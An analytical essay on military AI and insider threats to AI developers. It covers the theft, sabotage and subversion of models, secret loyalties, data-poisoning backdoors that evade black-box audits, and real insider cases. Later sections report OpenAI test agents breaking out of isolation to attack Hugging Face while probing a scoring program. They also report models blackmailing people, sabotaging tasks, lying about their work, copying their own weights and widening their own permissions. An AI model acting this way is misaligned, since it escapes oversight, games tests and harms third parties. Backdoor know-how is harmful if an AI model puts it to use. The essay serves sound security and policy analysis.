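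AI might also speed up the invention of new weapons by doing calculations, writing simulation software and suggesting designs, but there is little good public evidence for this. The nearest comparison is research on AI itself. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, which means it can help improve AI systems. Missile engineers might get similar help, but they would still have to build the missile, test it, find out why it failed and secure funding to produce it in large numbers. Software weapons avoid most of these delays. In Zero Energy, the models invented new attack techniques and used them in the same run.

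### Nuclear forces

Nuclear-armed states hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile trucks so that they can still retaliate if an enemy strikes first. A model that combined satellite images, intercepted signals and sonar well enough to track all of those submarines and trucks could in principle remove that protection. This is perhaps the clearest way AI could decide a war between great powers, if it could do so at all.

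There is little public evidence that any country is close to being able to destroy an enemy's hidden launchers in a single attack. The attacker would have to find nearly all of them at nearly the same moment. Suppose a country has 20 hidden launchers, and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.7 percent chance of destroying each launcher. Better software cannot change how far sound travels through seawater, which limits how well submarines can be detected, and nobody can rehearse the attack on the real launchers.

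The calculation assumes that the launchers succeed or fail independently. A cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders could disable many of them at once. Governments have protected those networks with this danger in mind, and a leader would be reckless to bet a country's survival on one exploit. But a government that fears such an attack might prepare to launch its weapons sooner, so even a false belief that AI has made one possible could be dangerous.

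### Would a lead be decisive?

Mitre raised the possibility of a "decisive wonder weapon" with the senators, according to The Washington Times (2025). He thinks artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people, might suddenly produce one and give a large advantage to whoever got it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that once AI can automate AI research, progress could become so fast that even a modest lead would be decisive in war.

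*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) connects Aschenbrenner's account, and a similar one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a scenario in which the US government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide. Although Barnett and Scher think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction by default, they list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate, difficult problem that even a country well ahead of its rivals would have to solve.

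Others reject the race but take the fear behind it seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) contrast their approach with calls to seize a "strategic monopoly", and expect rival states to deter such a project by threatening to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence especially important if there is good evidence that an adversary is about to gain a decisive advantage. This kind of deterrence may depend more on governments' beliefs about AI than on its actual capabilities, because a state has as much reason to sabotage a rival's developer when it wrongly believes the rival is about to gain such an advantage as when it is correct.

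Sceptics mainly argue that armies are slow to absorb new technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Inventing something first is often not enough to gain an advantage. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about the whole economy, that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects depend on how quickly people and institutions change.

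An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, replies that military AI isn't following the private sector's pattern. It cites the US military's reported use of Claude at the start of the Iran war, less than a day after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk. This is better evidence that the military depended on Claude than that it had adopted AI quickly, since Project Maven had begun nine years earlier.

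But the slow part was building Maven and teaching people to use it. The replacement of Claude suggests that the Pentagon can now put a better model into it within months. The sceptics' argument is much stronger for a country starting from nothing than for one that only has to upgrade. It is also weaker for cyberattacks, which a small team can carry out without reorganising an army. Scharre himself expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest, because logistics hold back physical war. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and that the real competition is over who can adopt it successfully.

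A lead may also be short. Many analysts once believed that China was several years behind the United States in military AI, according to Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*. The Chinese company DeepSeek undermined that belief in January 2025 when it released R1, a powerful model. Haigh, citing AISI, says open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four to six months. He expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, which they can do by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws. A leader who uses the time this way may become safer without gaining the power to defeat anyone.

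On present evidence, a better AI model is unlikely to be enough to win a war between major powers. It could give one side an important advantage for a few months, most plausibly in cyber operations and only if that side has forces ready to exploit it. This would change if, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, automated research made each month of lead worth far more than it is today.

### What a few months are worth

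One way to measure a lead is by the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of cybersecurity problems, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the models it tested afterwards exceeded that trend. On software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, AISI estimates a doubling time of about four months.

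If the length doubles every *d* months, a lead of *m* months multiplies it by 2^(*m*/*d*):

| Doubling time | Four-month lead | Six-month setback |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

Suppose the doubling time is four months. Halden, the invented developer, has a model that can handle 16-hour tasks, and a foreign rival four months behind has one that can handle 8-hour tasks. A saboteur then delays Halden's work by six months. Six months later, Halden still has its 16-hour model instead of one that can handle tasks of about 45 hours. The rival's model can now handle tasks of about 23 hours, which puts the rival ahead.

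Task length is a poor measure of military power. A model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't double the number of ships its owner has, or even the number of networks it can break into. The task lengths given for Halden also exceed what AISI can measure, since the longest task in its set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Those tasks have no defenders, and a model that fails one time in five might be useless for an operation that allows only one attempt.

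The value of a lead also depends on whether it crosses an important threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, whereas GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. That difference would be decisive for an attacker who needed to get into that network, but it wouldn't help against a network that both models could break into, or that neither could. A lead of a few months could therefore be irrelevant for a year and then suddenly matter a great deal.

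This affects what theft and sabotage are worth. If Halden's rival steals the 16-hour model, it catches up immediately, but Halden will regain a twofold lead in four months unless the rival can improve the model at the same pace. Algorithmic secrets would help it do that. If open-weight models really do trail by only four to six months, a thief who is slow to use stolen weights could have downloaded a similar model for free. Stolen weights are therefore most valuable to someone who already has a use for them.

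Sabotage is also more damaging when progress is fast, because losing the same six months sets Halden back by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.7. It would do the most harm just before a war or just before a model crosses an important threshold, and an insider is better placed than an outsider to know when that is. The calculation leaves out subversion. A model that secretly works for the enemy could score just as well on every task, and its owner would count it as part of the lead.

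## What harm could an insider do to an AI developer?

An insider at Halden who wants to help a foreign state could, roughly from easiest to hardest, listen in on colleagues, take algorithmic secrets, copy the weights, spoil a training run or subvert the finished model. The order depends on the person's job. An engineer who runs the computing cluster could stop a training run in a minute, but might have no way to hear what the research director tells her deputies.

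### Listening in

An insider can eavesdrop by attending a meeting, belonging to a chat channel or spending a few minutes alone in a conference room. None of this requires special rights on any computer.

Some ways of listening in on colleagues are easier to detect than others. OpenAI found a recorder in its conference room a few days after someone hid it there, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, but an employee who just remembers what colleagues say leaves nothing to find. The company cannot take back what a listener has heard, though much of it goes out of date within months.

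For an army that uses Halden's model, the most damaging leaks would probably show a foreign intelligence service when the next model will reach classified networks, or which faults the testers found and accepted. A saboteur would want the same information to time a delay so that it does the most harm.

### Taking algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than model weights because they are spread across many places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways they can leak. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough, so a thief needs little more than an ordinary research job. The experts consulted for the report rated human routes, which include honest employees who say too much at a conference, as highly feasible for every level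 of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states.

The same report gives a way to estimate what the secrets are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If Halden's methods are eight months ahead of a rival's, the rival could steal them and get twice as much from its existing chips. If they are two years ahead, it could get eight times as much. This probably overstates the value of theft, because researchers published many of the improvements made in those years and anyone could use them.

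Halden might never find out. Access logs may show that someone copied files, but they don't record a conversation or a photograph of a screen. Prosecutors allege that the OpenAI engineer also photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). A rival's sudden progress is also weak evidence of theft. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed insiders among the routes by which Chinese companies could obtain American algorithmic secrets, but warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft. China's AI engineers are innovative and may have found the same method themselves.

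Nobody can undo this kind of theft, but its military effect is slow. The army's own model works as before, and the enemy still has to get enough chips and spend months training a model. But the enemy can use what it learned in every later model.

### Copying the weights

Fewer people need access to the weights, and a company can keep them on a small number of well-guarded servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, also fills about two terabytes. Halden could notice a transfer that large within hours if someone is monitoring the network, but otherwise it might not notice at all.

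Once an insider has stolen a model's weights, the developer can do very little. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that theft, unlike misuse inside the company, removes the model from the developer's control entirely. The thief can train away the model's safety measures and use the model to speed up their own AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

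The best time to steal a model is before its release. A state that wants to match the leading developer, rather than trail it by months, would have to steal a model still in internal use, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also work with versions that lack the usual safety filters, which would save a thief the effort of removing them.

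An army would then face an enemy that had the same model and could practise against it. A foreign service could run its copy for months without sending any requests to Halden's machines, and learn which decoys the model mistakes for real vehicles. An army that knew about the theft would have good reason to change models quickly, but the Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude shows how hard that can be.

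### Halting or degrading training

An insider can spoil a training run only with access to the cluster or the training software. Engineers know within minutes if the run stops, but they may not notice slightly wrong results until the model does badly on its tests.

Developers can usually recover by returning to the last good snapshot of the model and repeating the work since then. Suppose Halden's engineers discover damage three weeks after it began. They would lose about three weeks of work, plus the time needed to find the cause. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a three-week delay would leave Halden's best model handling tasks about 11 percent shorter than it otherwise would have, which is irritating but not disastrous. A six-month setback would require something worse, such as destroyed snapshots, ruined machines or a fault that nobody could trace.

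The effects of sabotaging research can last longer. A person or an AI agent could corrupt safety research or the tests the company uses to make decisions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that such damage may build up over time and be hard to detect, especially when AI models help train their successors. The company can restore a model's weights from an old snapshot, but by then people may have made several decisions based on a false result.

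An insider who ruined a training run would delay an army's next model but wouldn't affect the one it already has. Shutting down the servers that run the army's current model would be much worse, because targeting cells would immediately have to work at the speed they did before they had it. Some of OpenAI's staff with security clearances could presumably cause such an outage.

Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to try to degrade models at the capability level they were writing about, because AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development and the United States and China were not in an urgent race. They expected this to change as AI became central to weapons. Their assessment is less reassuring after a war in which Maven helped to strike thousands of targets.

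### Subverting a model

A sabotaged model works badly for everyone, whereas a subverted one works for the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne compare it to a sleeper agent.

Tampering with a model requires narrower access than stealing secrets, since the insider generally has to reach the private post-training data or be able to replace the finished model with a doctored copy. The amount of tampering can be small. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Frontier models are far larger, so the result may not apply to them exactly, but one employee could plausibly handle that many documents.

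Subversion could go unnoticed for months, or for the whole life of the model. It is also harder to undo than sabotage. Halden can return to a clean snapshot only if it knows when the tampering began, and it would still have to deal with everything the model produced in the meantime. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack that starts in late 2028 and results in a subverted coding model, which leaves security flaws in American software for nine months. Once this is discovered, nobody can tell which code is safe, and companies and the government rewrite years of work. That ending is probably too gloomy, since they could use an untampered model to find many of the flaws, but the cleanup would still be a very large job.

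An army would have similar trouble with plans, target lists and intelligence assessments. Banerjee and Aarne's military examples include an autonomous drone that works normally in testing but will not attack vehicles with a certain marking, and an analysis system that consistently underrates an adversary.

They also rate who is likely to attempt sabotage or subversion:

| Possible attacker | Rating | What holds the attacker back |
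|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Prosecution |
| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed | Little money or skill |
| Misaligned AI agents | Probably not yet able | Lack of intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation |
| Criminals | Not a leading concern | Little profit compared with theft or ransomware |

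These ratings are judgements with no numbers behind them. The rating for insiders is not a reason to worry about them less than about states, because a state that wants to tamper with private post-training data will usually need someone inside. A successful recruit belongs in both rows, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. Their rating for AI agents is the most out of date. Since they made it, OpenAI's Astra models have broken into a simulated company network without human help. That takes considerable intelligence and agency, though it doesn't show that a model would do this for goals of its own.

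### What makes a secret loyalty different

Secret loyalties are the most worrying kind of subversion because the attacker doesn't have to plan the harm in advance. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term "principal" for the person or state that benefits, which could be a hostile government, a company executive or some other powerful actor.

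They describe these loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty takes effect. At one end, the model waits for a narrow signal that the attacker chose, and at the other it continuously judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action breadth is how freely the model acts. It may do one fixed thing or choose whatever would help the principal most. A model that identifies missile launchers for an army could have any of these combinations:

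| | Does one fixed thing | Chooses how to help |
|---|---|---|
| **Waits for a narrow signal** | Overlooks launchers when a report contains a certain code name | Sees the code name and looks for the best way to mislead the analyst |
| **Judges when to act** | Overlooks launchers when it thinks a real strike is coming | Helps its principal in any task when it thinks nobody will notice |

Backdoor research mostly covers attacks in which the attacker chooses both the trigger and the bad behaviour during training, and the model learns to respond to one with the other. Some detection methods search for an unusually small change to the input that flips the model's answer, because this kind of backdoor creates such a shortcut. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a model which decides for itself when to act may have no such shortcut. Testers would have to look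 for signs that the model gives one actor's interests special weight.

The essay also describes some advantages for the defender. Testers can check for loyalty to each plausible principal, because only a limited number of people and governments could plausibly fill that role, whereas almost anything could be a trigger. A loyal model has to keep considering whether to act, which may leave traces in its reasoning even when it does nothing. For the loyalty to survive when the company replaces the model, the model has to influence its successor's training, which the company can watch closely.

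People disagree about how hard such a loyalty would be to instil. The essay argues that it probably takes much more tampered data than a simple backdoor does, because the model has to learn a goal that holds across many situations. A reader replied that a frontier model already knows what a well-known government wants and how a disloyal employee behaves, so a little training might be enough to make it act on that knowledge. The author agreed that the model would have this knowledge but still thought it would be harder to make it pursue the goal. This is an empirical question, and experiments so far have tested only the easy cases.

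### What small experiments have shown

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers built narrow loyalties into three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, the largest with 32 billion weights. Under certain conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants.

The researchers then tried several kinds of black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only what the model writes. Auditors who didn't know the principal could hardly tell the tampered models from untampered ones. Those who did know did better, but still missed most of what they were looking for. Checks on the training data worked better. They picked out tampered examples even when these were a small share of the data, though false alarms increased as the share fell.

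Checking the training data isn't always enough. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes another experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a model learned to favour the United Kingdom from data that researchers had filtered to remove explicit references to the country. Direct questions sometimes exposed the bias. However, naming the UK as a favourite country is very different from secretly making plans on its behalf.

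These results make narrow loyalties credible. But the researchers used models much smaller than frontier ones, controlled the training themselves, and had no colleagues reviewing their work, so a Halden employee would have a harder time. Kwon and colleagues also mention a frontier model in public use that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This resembles a loyalty, but under their definition, as Forethought summarizes it, it counts only if somebody caused it intentionally.

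### A targeting model that favours one state

Suppose an army uses Halden's model to judge whether suspicious sites hide missile launchers, based on intelligence reports and the results of image-recognition software. A Halden employee who secretly works for a state called Varn has tampered with the model so that it misses 10 percent of Varn's launchers, compared with 5 percent of other countries'.

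If Varn has 20 launchers, lowering the model's chance of recognising each one from 95 to 90 percent means that it will overlook only one more on average, two instead of one. But the chance that it recognises all 20 falls from 36 percent (0.95^20) to 12 percent (0.90^20), assuming that its mistakes are independent. If Varn's missiles carry nuclear warheads, this drop could matter more than anything else the model does.

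The army would struggle to discover the problem from events in the war. Even a model that nobody had sabotaged would miss at least two of the 20 launchers about 26 percent of the time, so if a couple of missiles came from sites the model had ruled out, it would look like bad luck.

A general test before deployment would probably miss it too. If the test used 1,000 known launchers from many countries, including 20 of Varn's, an untampered model would overlook about 50 and the tampered one about 51, while chance alone would typically change the total by about seven.

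Testers who suspected Varn could do much better. With 1,000 of Varn's launchers and 1,000 from elsewhere, they would expect the model to overlook about 100 of the first group and 50 of the second. Chance would typically change the gap by only about 12, so a gap of 50 would stand out. But the gap could appear even without sabotage, because Varn might be better at hiding its launchers. One way to check is to give the model the same report twice and change only the name of the country.

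*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Testing a model for secret loyalty to each of them, at 1,000 cases per principal, would take 25,000 cases plus a comparison group to check one task. A developer could afford to run this many cases, but writing them would be hard because they have to be realistic and someone has to know the right answers.

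Even this test works only because the model is always biased. If it overlooked Varn's launchers only when a report contained a code name used in real operations, the testers would see 5 percent in both groups and pass it. A model that could assess the situation might show no bias until the first week of a war. In the Qwen experiment, auditors often failed even when they knew the principal, which supports this pessimism.

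Comparison with another company's model is more promising because it can continue during real operations. Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are unlikely to match across companies, since the same attacker would have to get into each one. If a second model examined the same sites, the two would disagree about Varn's launchers more often than about anyone else's, and Halden's model would consistently differ in the same direction. The army would need a second model cleared for the same secrets. It would also need analysts with time to investigate disagreements, which a targeting cell of 20 people may not have. The comparison would also lose much of its value if one company pulled far ahead of the others, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

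Testers can also examine a model's internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne say this can often reveal backdoors that the model's behaviour doesn't, but that it is expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of weights or more.

### Could current models keep a secret loyalty?

There are good reasons to doubt the most alarming version of this threat, as Banerjee and Aarne did for the models they were writing about. In his later essay, Banerjee sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm, all of which have to hold together:

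- The training has to produce the loyalty that the attacker intended. He thinks this is already possible, or nearly so.
- The model has to hide the loyalty from its developer. He is least certain about this, because developers can read much of a model's reasoning and leave it no private way to communicate.
- The model has to be capable enough, and have enough access, to do something important for its principal. He expects this once AI can carry out AI research by itself.

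Training can also have unintended effects. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers trained models on insecure code and the models became malicious in general, even saying that AIs should enslave humans. If training in a hidden loyalty affected a model's other behavior this way, people would soon notice. Banerjee doesn't expect such side effects to protect anyone for long, because the loyalties in the Qwen and Phantom Transfer experiments stayed within their intended limits.

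Time is a bigger problem for the attacker. Later training may remove a loyalty, and companies keep training their models after release and replace them quickly. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An intelligence service with one good recruit might reasonably prefer to steal the weights, which are useful at once, rather than gamble on a loyalty that may be gone in two months. The attacker has somewhat longer on military networks, because connecting a new model to them takes a lot of work.

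This could change if models start training their successors. A loyal model could then pass its loyalty on, and the attacker would have to succeed only once. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that these attacks could become catastrophic when AI is as good at AI research as human experts. OpenAI's "High" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra for self-improvement does not mean the model has reached that point.

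So the sceptics are probably right, for now, about a model that plots on its own initiative for years. Their argument applies much less to the Varn example, because a model can miss a few more of one country's launchers without awareness, planning or any understanding of whom it serves. Banerjee and Aarne consider simple backdoors of that kind already technically feasible.

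## What have insiders, human and AI, actually done?

Insiders at technology companies have mostly taken information rather than damaged anything. Of five prominent cases, only ByteDance's involves a straightforward accusation of sabotage, and that accusation is based mainly on the company's own account.

| Case | Type | Outcome so far | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Twitter employees, 2014–2015 | Theft of users' data | One convicted, one left the country | Reportedly, a warning from outside the company |
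| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Theft of trade secrets | Convicted in January 2026 | A suspicious upload, then a talk to investors in Beijing |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Sabotage of model training | Dismissed and sued | Reportedly, unexplained failures in training |
| Changes to Grok's instructions, xAI, 2025 | Tampering, closest to subversion | Reversed by xAI | Users noticed odd answers |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Eavesdropping | Charged, pleaded not guilty | A routine check of a conference room |

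The case of Twitter (now X), a social network rather than an AI developer, shows how a foreign state can use a technology company's ordinary employees.

### Theft at Twitter and Google

In November 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Both men allegedly looked up users who criticised the Saudi government and passed on details, such as email and IP addresses, that could help to identify and find them. Prosecutors accused Alzabarah of opening the private data of 6,000 users between May and November 2015, and Abouammo of opening the data of two, according to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*. Prosecutors also said Saudi Arabia had paid Abouammo $300,000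 and given him a luxury watch.

Twitter reportedly learned of the problem in late 2015 from Western intelligence officials, not from its own monitoring. Alzabarah left the United States before prosecutors could charge him, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A jury found Abouammo guilty in 2022, so the only conviction concerns the smaller part of the alleged spying. A federal appeals court ruled on his case in December 2024 and refused to rehear it in March 2025. An appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) shows that Abouammo was still contesting the case after that.

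Linwei Ding's case is closer to frontier AI. Ding, a software engineer at Google, took files about the company's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them train a model together. A grand jury first indicted him on four counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. When the FBI arrested him in March 2024, the department alleged that he had stolen more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two companies in China. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which require proof that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

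According to the indictment, Ding began in May 2022 to paste text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turn the notes into PDFs and upload them to a personal account. In December 2023, Google questioned him about a later upload, and he replied that he only wanted evidence of his own work. Google found the earlier uploads after he had resigned, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. While Ding was in China, a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office door so that he seemed to be at work in the United States.

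Google employs some of the world's best security engineers, yet it took about 19 months to catch an employee copying files at his own desk. The verdict establishes that he stole the files, but not that any Chinese company built anything with them.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Investigators believe that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged in the case, put it there around 28 September. They say cameras filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October, though he had no permission to enter the room. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left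 elsewhere in the building. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Prosecutors have since alleged a much larger operation. They say investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Antena 3's Romanian report *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, based on the Financial Times, gives a total of more than 160 hours and says prosecutors think he recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government.

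If the recorder behind the television was there only from 28 to 30 September, it could have captured at most 72 hours, so it cannot account for all of this. If the prosecutors' figures are right, Alfozan must also have placed it there earlier or used other devices. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that his phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other meeting rooms. OpenAI may therefore have discovered the operation through its check only after most of the recording was done.

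Alfozan allegedly used AI at several stages. CBS News reports that he used his wife's chatbot account to research the recorder, including how to make it start when someone spoke and how to encrypt its memory card. He asked Codex, one of OpenAI's own tools, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. According to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities*, prosecutors also say that he had AI transcribe the recordings, renamed the files by content and uploaded some to Dropbox. AI reduces the time and skill an insider needs to find the right room, build a bug and sort through hundreds of hours of talk, but it also left investigators with a record of his questions.

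His lawyers say he was an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. If prosecutors have described the careful filing accurately, it is hard to reconcile with that account, but it doesn't show whom the recordings were for. Prosecutors point to his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and to a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. The defence replies that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview on 6 November.

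In October prosecutors said former OpenAI engineer Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. By November they had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A week later one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. These statements can both be true, since he could have had the material without stealing it for anyone's benefit. OpenAI has said it has no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

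Alfozan is still charged with only one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that the district judge set the trial for 20 January 2027 and worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. The defence plans to ask for a delay. Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused bail in October, but on 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release because of Alfozan's Saudi connections, and they were due to argue the motion on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). They had already cited Alzabarah's departure as a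 reason to keep Alfozan in jail.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and tampering at xAI

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The intern had reportedly put harmful code into shared files because of a grievance over computing resources. According to online rumours, this disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

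The true cost to ByteDance was probably nearer to the lawsuit's figure than to the rumours, since the company had reason to play down the damage in public but to claim all of it in court. That is a small sum for a company of its size. But interns are among the least trusted people in any company, and this one apparently had enough access to spoil colleagues' work, so someone who ran the whole cluster could do far more damage.

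The two incidents at xAI involved the instructions that the company adds to every conversation with its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found that these included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. In May Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The company said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change in the early hours. It did not name the person. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, and some critics doubted the company's account.

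The change to Grok's instructions was closer to subversion than to sabotage, because whoever made it apparently wanted Grok to promote a view rather than to work badly. It was also clumsy, since users noticed Grok raising the subject unprompted, and xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old instructions because nobody had altered the weights. An insider with the same access could have misled one group of users about one subject with much less risk, and Grok's users now include Pentagon staff on GenAI.mil.

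### How many cases stay hidden?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. The two large cases of 2026 don't change this, since Ding took technical files and OpenAI sees no sign that Alfozan touched its weights. But some weights have leaked after developers gave copies to outsiders. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's Llama, which the company had shared only with approved researchers. In 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. These leaks are weak evidence of how well developers protect the weights they keep to themselves.

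An absence of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose ten companies have each developed frontier models for three years, which makes 30 company-years, and nobody has confirmed a single theft. If thefts happen independently and a share *d* of them comes to light, the highest yearly rate per company that fits this record, with 95 percent confidence, is about 3/(30 × *d*):

| Share of thefts that come to light | Highest plausible rate per company |
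|---|---|
| All | 0.1 a year |
| Half | 0.2 a year |
| One in ten | 1 a year |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero in every row. But nobody knows *d*, and if it is as low as one in ten, a record of no known thefts is compatible with one theft per company every year.

There are good reasons to think *d* is low. Theft can leave no trace, and sabotage can pass for an accident, which may partly explain why so few cases of sabotage are known. Companies also have little incentive to announce what they find. ByteDance commented after rumours had spread, and xAI after its users had complained. A developer that discovers a disloyal employee early can dismiss them without the public ever hearing of it.

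The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often each kind of harm occurs, but they are better evidence of what is possible. Neither Ding nor the Twitter employees needed the skills of an elite hacker. Ding used a laptop and a notes app, and the Twitter employees used tools that their jobs gave them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident involving AI agents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they attacked some of OpenAI's own systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

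The agents don't seem to have been trying to hurt anyone, though Hugging Face still suffered a real intrusion. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI was running a test and had every reason to be watching. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

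The incident is hard to classify as theft, sabotage or eavesdropping. Theft comes closest, because the agents were after information, but no person had decided to steal anything. The agents were insiders at OpenAI, which had given them accounts and machines. For Hugging Face, which had given them neither, it was an ordinary attack from outside.

### Are AI agents insiders?

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that misaligned AI models are insider risks under US government definitions. Those definitions require that someone has authorised access and does something with it that can damage national security. They do not require intent, which helps Apollo's argument a great deal because nobody has to settle whether a model really has goals before counting it as a risk.

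AI models such as the one in Maven now meet the access condition, and Apollo points out that they may also learn a lot about the weaknesses of the systems they defend. Researchers have also seen models take harmful actions, such as blackmailing people, sabotaging tasks, lying about what they had done and trying to copy their own weights to another machine. Some have secretly given themselves wider permissions, which would make any later harm worse.

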